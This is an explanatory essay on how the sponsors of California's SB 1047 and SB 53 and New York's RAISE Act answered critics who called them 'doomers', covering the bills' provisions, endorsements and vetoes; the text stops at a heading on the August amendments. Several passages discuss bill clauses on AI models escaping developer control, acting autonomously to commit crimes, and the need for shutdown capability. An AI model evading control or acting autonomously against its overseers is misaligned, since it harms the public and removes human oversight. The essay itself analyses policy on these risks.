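# How sponsors of AI safety bills answered being called "doomers"

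## What the label says, and the bills it was aimed at

From 2024 to 2026, legislators in California, New York and several other US states wrote bills to put safety rules on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The bills mostly applied only to the few companies that could afford to train such models. They were meant to prevent large-scale harms, such as someone building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help or an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid. Opponents, who included venture capital firms, software companies and several eminent computer scientists, argued about liability and paperwork. Many of them also called the bills' supporters "doomers", people obsessed with the idea that AI will destroy humanity. Each bill's sponsor, the legislator who introduced it and steered it through the legislature, had to decide how to answer.

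### The word and its three charges

"Doomer" predates the debate over AI. In the 2000s it was forum slang for people who expected oil to run short and society to collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan made the doomer a cartoon character, a smoking man in his twenties who had given up, and writers soon applied the word to climate pessimists. AI researchers had a related term, "p(doom)", for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and it spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, described the fight over the first California bill as "doomers" against "accelerationists", people who want AI built as fast as possible. She added that this framing hid serious questions on both sides.

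Some people who fear AI call themselves doomers. The Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which collects the recollections of the bill's supporters, cheerfully calls its own camp "AI doomers". Others in that camp dislike the word. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that it leads people to think less clearly, because arguments go nowhere once they involve someone's identity. Legislators have a particular reason to share this complaint, because nothing in a bill's text can refute a claim about what kind of person wrote it.

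Critics of SB 1047, the first California bill, used the word to make three charges.

One charge was that the danger is science fiction. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who founded the research group Google Brain, made it with some authority. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), he celebrated the governor's veto of the bill and looked forward to a time when legislators would find it harder to pass "laws based on science fiction rather than science". He complained that "AI safety" had come to mean a set of speculative risks, and argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. Mark Lemley, a law professor, gave a milder version in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, calling the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and suggesting that people were mistaking fluent speech for intelligence. But Geoffrey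 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, backed the bill.

The best-documented charge was that effective altruists and their donors wrote the bill. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill, "drafting it in all but name", and had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder in this area. Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, made a similar charge in a comment reported by Goldman, "EA just doing EA things."

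Much of this was public knowledge. In California an outside group that promotes a bill, and often helps to write it, can act as its official co-sponsor, and the Center for AI Safety did so openly. The other two co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that contributed a plan for a public computing cluster and that, Astral Codex Ten jokes, "isn't part of our conspiracy". Accountable AI's commentary *SB 1047* came from a writer who had expected to dislike the bill but decided, after amendments, that it was not simply a vehicle for billionaire-funded "AI doomers". Whether a duty to test models is sensible doesn't depend on who drafted it, but the money does matter in judging whether a sponsor's public reasons were the same as his allies' reasons.

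The remaining charge was that fear of AI serves big companies that want the government to hobble their rivals. *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, included the claim that SB 1047 "would help powerful firms stifle competition". As in other industries, compliance costs weigh more on small firms than on large ones, so a rule that seems to burden large firms can protect them. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page from Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, quoted the group Freedom with AI more bluntly calling it "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps".

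The charge of regulatory capture fitted SB 1047 badly. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which is more than small firms spend, although Yacine Jernite of the open-source company Hugging Face pointed out to Goldman that public bodies and coalitions of researchers also train large models. The Nation (2024) reported in August that none of the major AI companies, the supposed beneficiaries, supported the bill and that Google and Meta were fighting it hard. Even Ball listed Big Tech among the critics. The charge persisted, and it fitted Anthropic better, since that AI company does favour some regulation. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

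Critics seldom separated the science-fiction charge from the donor charge. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post on SB 1047 in the newsletter From the New World, attributed the bill to "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believe in human extinction. That phrase combines both charges, so a sponsor who rebutted only one would leave the other unanswered.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

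Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In June 2024, for example, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened their analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who feared "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction".

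Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm that humanity would survive, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to make a nerve agent and killing several hundred people with it. Each bill sets its own threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) uses the term "critical harm", which covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that commits what would be a serious crime while acting with little human supervision. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the later California law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

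People often conflate existential and catastrophic risks. Fortune (2024) wrote that the supporters of SB 1047 feared "existential threats, like increased risks to critical infrastructure", but that example is a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one.

A sponsor can legislate on catastrophe without mentioning extinction because any event that wiped out humanity would also exceed a statutory threshold of fifty deaths. Many of the same precautions also help with both risks. Testing a model, protecting it from theft and being able to switch it off are useful against a terrorist and against an AI system that escapes its developers' control. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of the ways an incident can count as catastrophic, and the legislature's findings mention "loss of control", but neither the findings nor the definitions mention extinction.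 A claim about catastrophe is also much easier to defend in a hearing than one about extinction. The case for an AI-assisted attack assumes only that criminals will use a capable tool, while the case for extinction usually depends on ideas that Ball singled out for ridicule, such as an AI that feigns friendliness or one that rapidly improves itself.

A lawsuit can compensate the survivors of a chemical attack and deter other careless companies, but after extinction nobody would be left to sue. A legislator concerned about extinction ought therefore to care most about duties that apply before a model is released. SB 1047 had a strong one, a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but neither of the laws that followed has it.

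### Three bills and two governors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Besides the release ban, it would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

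Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and requires all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

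In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It mainly requires AI developers to publish a safety plan and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be heavily amended. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

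Procedure explains much of the difference between those endings. A California governor can sign a bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* explains that a two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto. CalMatters (2024) found that lawmakers last did this in 1979, although nearly all of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics in California, attributed this to party loyalty and self-protection, because a governor who is overridden tends to veto more bills, especially those of members who voted against him. SB 1047 had too little support for an override anyway. Astral Codex Ten reports that it passed the Senate 29 to 9, which was enough, but passed the Assembly 49 to 15, where an override takes 54 votes.

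New York's governor can also agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to pass a second bill amending it. These second bills are called chapter amendments. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from the good-government group Reinvent Albany, gives an example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but fears bad press from a veto, so she signs it in return for a second bill that sets the limit at $12,000. The limit is $2,000 until the second bill becomes law. The parties negotiate in private and reach only a handshake agreement, and the original sponsors usually introduce the amendment themselves. The group says that at worst the process can gut a bill and undo what the legislature intended, and that journalists are less likely to cover changes the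 public will find hard to follow.

Hochul used the device on the RAISE Act. In her memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a phrase that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes. Her opening offer was to replace the whole text with California's. The sponsors won back some of their provisions, but not their ban on releasing unsafe models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) records that a duty to report on the risk replaced the ban.

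### Five answers and two measures

Sponsors answered the label in five ways, and often in several at once.

The light-touch answer is that a bill requires little, covers few companies and mostly writes into law what they already promise. Wiener told Goldman in July 2024, "This is a light touch, basic safety bill." This answer makes the three charges matter less without disputing any of them, because there is less reason to care who drafted a modest rule.

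A sponsor can cite support from leading scientists, AI companies or their staff to show that the bill is not a fringe cause. This works well against the charge that the bill is science fiction. But someone who believes in regulatory capture would expect an AI company to endorse the bill, as Sacks showed with Anthropic.

Distancing means saying that the bill is not about extinction, whatever some of its supporters believe, as Wiener did in his 2024 letters. This moves the argument to weapons and cyberattacks, where the sponsor's case is stronger, but it works only until a supporter says otherwise. Astral Codex Ten describes SB 1047 as a bill to "reduce the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophes".

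Sponsors who choose confrontation turn questions about money back on their critics by naming the people who fund the attacks and what those funders stand to gain. Bores did this with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, among others. In the same period he also gave the fifth answer, avowal, which is that extinction is a real risk and a reason to legislate. Avowal is hard to reconcile with the light-touch answer, because a sponsor who thinks humanity is at stake has to explain why the law should fine a company at most $1 million per violation, as SB 53 does.

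Comparing the answers requires two measures. The first is whether the bill became law, and with which provisions, since a New York bill can win the governor's signature but lose its strictest duty in the process. The second is which of their reasons the sponsor left out in public. This is harder to judge, because a legislator who never mentions extinction may simply not be worried about it. The fair evidence is what the same person said elsewhere or at another time, and what people who helped with the bill said it was for. Astral Codex Ten gives a weak example of the second kind of evidence. The author's former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator and later heard that he had taken it to heart.

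Neither measure can show that an answer caused a result. Bills pass or fail for many reasons, and governors do not always give the real ones. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) contains no complaint about doomers. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill picked out models by their size instead of by how people use them. The supporters behind Astral Codex Ten did not believe him, and blamed wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall campaign. In Albany, having a California law to copy strongly influenced the terms. Hochul's first proposal was SB 53 nearly word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

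There are also very few cases, and sponsors changed their wording and their bills at the same time. Wiener called SB 1047 light-touch, but it failed. The bill he got signed a year later was lighter, with no release ban or annual audit, so its success can't be credited to the description alone.

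## February to August 2024: Wiener says SB 1047 is not about extinction

Wiener published a detailed outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The state Senate passed it that May by 32 votes to 1, according to CalMatters, but many people in the AI industry found it alarming. Between May and August, Wiener answered them in three long public letters and several interviews. He began by explaining how little the bill asked of companies, and he did not respond in writing to the charge that its supporters were doomers until the last letter.

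### The open letter of 20 May

Wiener wrote *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) after several weeks of argument about the bill on social media. He said the bill would not require a licence to train or release a model, make doing so punishable by prison, or give private citizens a new right to sue. Developers would have to test any model more powerful than those already on the market. If a test showed a material risk of catastrophe, they would have to take reasonable steps to reduce that risk, though not to eliminate it.

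To show that this was "light touch", Wiener listed three stronger ideas that he had rejected. The first was automatic liability, which would make a company pay for any damage its model caused, however careful it had been. The second was licensing, which would require a company to get the state's approval before releasing a frontier model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023, so on this point Wiener was asking for less than Altman had. The third was letting members of the public sue developers under the bill. Only the state's attorney general could do that, although victims would keep their existing right to sue for negligence.

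Here Wiener defended the bill as light-touch with claims that readers could check, and most of them were accurate. But he also wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". The bill at that time directed developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded in June that this word might only oblige a developer to try not to release the model. The committee's amendments replaced it with an outright prohibition. In July, Wiener made the narrower claim that the bill did not ban models "above a certain size".

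Wiener also played down the bill's penalties, calling them "extremely modest" except for repeated and flagrant offences. But the maximum for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

Wiener's letter was cautious about the danger and did not mention extinction. He wrote that the bill dealt only with "concrete and specific risks of catastrophic harm", such as mass casualties from a new biological weapon. He wanted to count only marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people can already do with tools like Google. Anyone can look up how to make a bomb, but a search engine won't design a new pathogen and plan its release. He conceded that no existing model had such abilities, that the next generation probably wouldn't either, and that "maybe frontier AI models never will". This was a risky admission for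 a sponsor whose critics accused him of science fiction, but it fit his answer that the bill was light-touch, since a company whose model passed its tests would have little more to do.

At a town hall soon afterwards he repeated, "I want this to be light touch," according to *Wiener*, a report of the event in the newsletter Transformer. He also announced that the bill would cover only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, argued for acting before a model's release. He said that terrorism is already illegal, but that does not stop a terrorist organisation from using a powerful model, and a prison sentence after a mass killing comes too late.

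### The reply to two investors

Wiener was angrier in July, when he addressed *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, while they had been telling startup founders that it would send developers to prison, effectively ban open-source models, and drive companies out of California.

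The prison claim had some basis, because the bill at that stage required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest but mistaken prediction about a model could not qualify. Moving headquarters out of California would not exempt a company, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Wiener also said that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" as rivals to San Francisco and Silicon Valley.

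Wiener was right on both points. Objections about open source were harder to answer. He had amended the bill so that developers no longer had to be able to shut down models that had left their possession, but a company that published a model would still have had to take reasonable care against harm by people who later modified it. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the bill's best-known co-sponsor. He acknowledged on 80,000 Hours, a podcast with ties to effective altruism, that critics had good-faith objections on this point.

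Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, dismissed the bill that summer as the work of effective altruists. Wiener's letter to the firm corrected false statements about the bill's text and did not discuss anyone's beliefs. He also wrote that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the "godfathers of AI", had endorsed the bill and urged policymakers to address the risks it identified.

Hinton and Bengio are hard to dismiss as cranks, but their support was awkward for Wiener, who would soon deny that SB 1047 was about extinction. Both had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quotes the statement and names both men as signatories.

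### "I'm not a doomer"

In July, Kelsey Piper of Vox asked Wiener about objections to the bill, and he brought up the doomer charge himself. He said some opponents had been claiming that "this is all science fiction" and that anyone focused on safety belonged to a cult. He called AI models powerful and exciting and added, "I'm not a doomer in any respect." He then accused the critics of contradicting themselves by also protesting that they could not possibly be liable if these supposedly fictional catastrophes happened.

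The contradiction is weaker than he suggested, because a company can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still object to paying for tests, audits and lawyers. Luisa Rodriguez raised this objection when she interviewed Calvin for 80,000 Hours and he argued that a developer whose model causes no harm has nothing to fear. Calvin answered that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training the model. For a $100 million model, that is between $1 million and $9 million, a substantial sum but small compared with the investment it protects.

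At the end of *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), a 5 August episode of the legal site Lawfare's podcast, the host, Kevin Frazier, asked Wiener for his p(doom). Wiener gave no number, but recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had said 15 per cent, which he called "still concerning". Then he said, "I'm not focused on doomsday," and, "I'm not a doomer." He was concerned about attacks that shut down the power grid or the banking system, which criminals already attempt, and contrasted these with robots "taking over" and killing people.

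Wiener found a 15 per cent chance of doom concerning, so he didn't regard the idea as absurd. He was declining to argue about it. He offered grid attacks as "a very tangible thing that people can get their heads around". That is a reason to use them as an example when talking to voters, but a weaker reason to think them a greater danger. In 1960 people could easily picture a nuclear war but had much more trouble picturing a hole in the ozone layer.

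### The letter to Zoe Lofgren

Wiener made the argument in full six days after the Lawfare interview, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated 11 August. He was replying to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, who had written to him opposing the bill. She complained that it addressed "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses.

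Wiener began by writing that certain opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'" whose worries come from science fiction and the *Terminator* films. "Whatever the debate" about those worries, he wrote, such existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation". This wording leaves open whether AI could cause extinction and whether the bill might also cover that risk.

He then said the bill focused on "severe and very tangible risks", such as AI models that help someone create a new pathogen or carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the grid or the banks. He added that President Biden's executive order on AI discussed the same types of risk, and that concern about them was widespread among national security experts. As an example, he quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who had objected to leaving technology companies to decide "the fate of our national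 security and maybe the fate of the world". He quoted her in the same paragraph in which he denied any preoccupation with the end of the world.

Evidence that the harms were not imaginary came next, nearly all of it about weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, recommended testing for this threat. Bloomberg had quoted an expert who tested one model intensively and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago" to "quite good". Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and said that "today we cannot defend against those things".

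Wiener's evidence was all testimony, and he cited no test results. It also fits poorly with his May letter, which said that even the next generation of models would probably lack hazardous capabilities. By August he was citing reports that existing models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level" in bioweapons. But most of his sources had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and two were companies describing the risks of their own products.

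From this he concluded that lawmakers should act with caution, given the evidence of the risks and of the "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential) harms they enable". A reader who thinks AI takeover is nonsense can accept every step of this argument. The word "necessarily" is apt because an engineered pandemic might kill a million people or, in the worst case, nearly everyone.

Wiener's argument depends most on which risks developers had acknowledged, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. He could have told Lofgren that the industry's own leaders took that risk seriously, but he chose to cite them only on weapons. Bores, in New York, later acknowledged the risk openly.

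Wiener also answered Lofgren's complaint that he was neglecting present harms. He explained that Congress often packs many proposals into one large bill, whereas California's legislature usually considers them one by one, so nobody expects a single bill to solve every problem. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature that session, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated discrimination, and observed that a number of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of them. This was a strong argument against anyone who claimed to oppose SB 1047 only because present harms mattered more, though it did not apply to Lofgren.

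### What the bill covered

Wiener's letters focused on weapons and cyberattacks, but the bill's definition of critical harm also covered crimes by a model acting on its own, which is relevant to the *Terminator* comparison.

The version of SB 1047 that both houses passed included a clause on harm caused by a model acting "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The model's conduct would have to be a crime if a human did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. The clause would apply if a company's AI agent, left to run on its own, defrauded people of $500 million, even if no terrorist or hacker was involved. Wiener did not mention the clause in any of the three letters or in either interview.

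The clause on autonomous crime was already in the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April, which covered damage by a model that "autonomously engages in conduct that would be criminal". That version also required developers not to begin training if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", might use the model's dangerous capabilities to cause critical harm. That duty had been removed by August, but the clause on autonomous crime remained after every round of amendment for which the committees' papers include a text or summary.

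Similarly, developers would have had to report incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bill listed escape separately from theft. Developers' safety plans also had to address the possibility that a model could be used to create another dangerous model. This covered a milder version of the self-improving AI that Ball had mocked, though it would also have applied to a person who used one model to build another dangerous one.

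SB 1047 also required a developer, before it started training a covered model, to be able to shut down the training, the model itself and every copy under its control. The developer had to describe in its safety plan when it would do so. It also had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, in case hospitals or power companies had come to depend on the model.

The shutdown duty addresses the fear of an uncontrollable AI better than the fear of terrorists. Outsiders can't normally use a model that is still in training, so the ability to halt training protects mainly against a dishonest employee, an intruder, or the model itself. The duty also did not apply to private copies, which a terrorist can run once a company has published a model's weights. Shutdown would still help against criminals who used a model through the company's servers, but the staff of the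 Assembly privacy committee explained the provision as a way to deal with "rogue models" that developers control.

An earlier draft of the bill exempted harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the AI model. In June the same staff pointed out that this might exempt the maker of "an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree", because the maker could just as easily have stabbed people with a knife. The committee narrowed the exemption. Seven weeks later Wiener told Lawfare's listeners that he was not talking about robots killing people.

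Wiener was right that SB 1047 was not about extinction. The legislature's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction, and a fraud or even a massacre by an AI system would fall far short of ending humanity. But his examples were misleading about loss of control of AI, because they all involved human criminals, while the bill also covered harm done by AI systems themselves.

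### Who wanted the bill, and why

Wiener told Piper that the idea grew out of salons and dinners with AI engineers and startup founders in San Francisco in early 2023. Calvin similarly said that people at San Francisco gatherings talked about these risks a lot, and that Wiener became "really taken with" the subject. Wiener published his outline, then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. The three co-sponsors joined at that stage, and Calvin described their job as putting "additional technical meat on the bones". He added that Wiener was "very deeply in the details", unlike legislators who leave them to their staff.

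This partly supports Ball's charge that the Center effectively drafted the bill. Astral Codex Ten agrees that much of the bill's detail came from the co-sponsors. But by both accounts, Wiener had the idea first and then sought help. Both accounts come from supporters of the bill, who had an interest in making him look independent. The best evidence that he was independent is the September 2023 outline.

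The co-sponsors had different priorities. Economic Security Project Action cared about market concentration and told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller firms need. Encode Justice wrote about national security and public safety. Astral Codex Ten assumes that someone struck a deal to put Economic Security Project Action's wishes and those of the safety advocates into one bill.

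The Center for AI Safety, the bill's best-known co-sponsor, was much more direct about extinction. In April, four months before Wiener told Lofgren that extinction was not the focus, the Center quoted its own 2023 statement on extinction in its written case to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It also quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the need to check that new models could not "replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm".

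Legislative staff did the same. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that the bill would make developers "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The staff replied that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said the opposite, and quoted the extinction statement as proof. They also noted that the legislature had already endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, in 2018. One of the principles calls for recognising that the risks of AI are "potentially catastrophic or existential".

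In June the Assembly staff went further, describing the amended bill as "a strong framework for effective oversight" against a loss of control that could end in human extinction. On the same page they wrote that its requirements were "not onerous". These claims are in tension, since a company might reasonably ask why basic risk assessments would be enough to prevent extinction.

Wiener's own statement, which both committees printed in the same words, did not mention extinction. He spoke of "responsible, appropriate guardrails" and the hard lessons of letting new technology grow unchecked. By June the Center's printed argument no longer mentioned extinction either, and cited danger to citizens and national security. The Center may have changed its argument, or the Assembly staff may have picked a different passage.

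Calvin gave a similar account of the bill's risks in an interview recorded eight days after Wiener's letter to Lofgren. When Rodriguez asked which risks the bill addressed, Calvin named weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that cause havoc while "evading human control". He said all three came from Biden's executive order. Wiener's letter had named two of the three and cited the same order as a list of the "same types of risks".

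### A hidden motive or an open record

Critics could conclude that Wiener's denial was a sales technique that deprived the public of the real argument for some of the bill's provisions. The group that helped write the bill was best known for warning about extinction, and some of the bill's duties make most sense if an AI system might escape control, yet Wiener explained the bill to the public with stories about criminals. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, strengthens this case because it openly gave existential catastrophe as the bill's target in a post published after the governor's veto.

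Defenders can answer that a law's effect depends on its text. The attorney general would have had to point to mass casualties, hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, or the threat of either. No court would have asked what the Center for AI Safety believed about superintelligence. Brookings, a Washington think tank, made this argument in September 2024 when it urged the governor to judge the bill by its text rather than by popular misrepresentations of it. Supporters also had different reasons for backing the bill, and Economic Security Project Action's had nothing to do with extinction.

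The defenders have the stronger argument on secrecy, because the extinction statement was in the committee papers, which any legislator, reporter or lobbyist could read, and the Center's sponsorship was official. But judging the bill by its text doesn't fully defend Wiener, because the text includes clauses on autonomous AI. A legislator who read only his letters would not have learned that the bill covered an AI system acting by itself, and might have wondered why a company needed to be able to stop its own training run.

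Some of the disagreement is only about words. Astral Codex Ten counts AI-assisted bioterrorism among the "smaller" existential risks that have come into view since safety advocates began worrying about runaway superintelligence, and gives it as an example of what motivated the bill. Wiener called the same danger catastrophic and not necessarily existential. He and his allies often feared the same event, and he chose the term that would sound less strange in Sacramento.

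In describing the bill, Wiener left out the danger behind its clauses on autonomous AI instead of just renaming it. He could have said, without mentioning extinction or robots, that companies were building systems meant to act on their own and that someone should check what those systems might do. That would have explained the bill's shutdown requirement. His next bill, SB 53, listed a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks.

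## August and September 2024: endorsements, amendments and a veto

In his letters, Wiener mostly asked readers to trust his own account of SB 1047. From August he could also cite endorsements from others. But eminent people both supported and opposed the bill, which severely tested this way of answering the "doomer" charge.

### Who supported the bill

On 7 August Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the governor and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they described "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI" and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". TIME quoted a passage in which they called the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks. When Wiener called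 the bill light-touch, he usually meant that it asked for little more than companies had already promised. A sceptic could accept his argument without believing in any danger, whereas the professors' argument persuades only readers who already think the danger is great.

Hinton caused a similar difficulty. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the senator calling SB 1047 "a light touch, commonsense measure". A few paragraphs later, it quoted Hinton welcoming the bill and saying he wanted "legislation with real teeth". Both men may have been right, since a bill can have few duties and heavy fines, but an opponent could easily have quoted one against the other.

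Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological threats, was more useful against the "doomer" label because his concern did not depend on AI going rogue. He warned that adversaries might steal a powerful AI system from a leading company, and praised the bill's security requirements, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*.

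Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten was most excited about him because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats", a label that did not fit Musk. But he had worried about AI for years, so he was not a new convert. The post gives much of the credit for his support to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI on safety. Anyone who suspected that a small network was behind the bill could trace its most famous business supporter back to a co-sponsor. Hendrycks had already given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest.

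Anthropic's support was the most informative, because the company would have had to obey the law. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It reported that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. It also said that voluntary promises were not enough, because some companies still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. The letter never mentions extinction. It is good evidence against the charge of science fiction, but it does not answer the charge of regulatory capture.

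Staff at other AI companies backed the bill against their employers' wishes. The co-sponsors counted more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies among their supporters. Employees also influenced the text. The Markup (2024) reported that the Assembly privacy committee recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers soon after workers at OpenAI and Google published an open letter about AI risk. The bill would have let workers report a dangerous model to the attorney general even if the company had broken no law. Because they build these systems, the employees were hard to dismiss as ignorant of them, but their letter had warned of human extinction, which made them easy to call doomers.

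The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and more than a hundred film and television artists presented the opposite problem. They showed that the bill had support well outside effective altruism, but many of them had other concerns. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Ball wrote that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill because they disliked AI. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the union's letter to the governor was mostly about copied voices and lost jobs. A later open letter from artists put more emphasis on existential risk, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor who consistently supported the bill, is a long-standing effective altruist.

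Opponents also commissioned a poll that described the bill in hostile terms. Supporters and opponents then agreed on a fairer wording, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten. The co-sponsors instead publicised a figure of 77 per cent. Even the lower figure makes it hard to describe the bill as a sect's project, although few voters can have studied its clauses.

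### Who opposed it

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer sent 14 pages in early August. Pirate Wires (2024) summarised his complaints that the bill was "troublingly vague", would stifle innovation, and favoured companies that keep their models private over those that publish them.

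Opponents also had endorsements, including one from Andrew Ng. Perhaps the most effective came from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", who argued in a Fortune opinion article that the bill was well-meant but would harm American innovation. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li as California's top AI academic when she opposed the bill. Bengio (2024, *Yoshua Bengio*) replied to Li in the same magazine, calling SB 1047 a "light touch and measured first step".

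Li had founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a financial interest that her admirers in Congress did not mention. Astral Codex Ten complained about this funding. But the bill's supporters could not consistently object when critics examined the Center for AI Safety's donors and then treat Li's investors as a refutation of her argument. A legislator who saw Hinton and Bengio on one side and Li and Ng on the other could conclude that the danger was a respectable concern, but could not tell from the number of professors on each side whether this bill was the right response.

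### The amendments of 15 August

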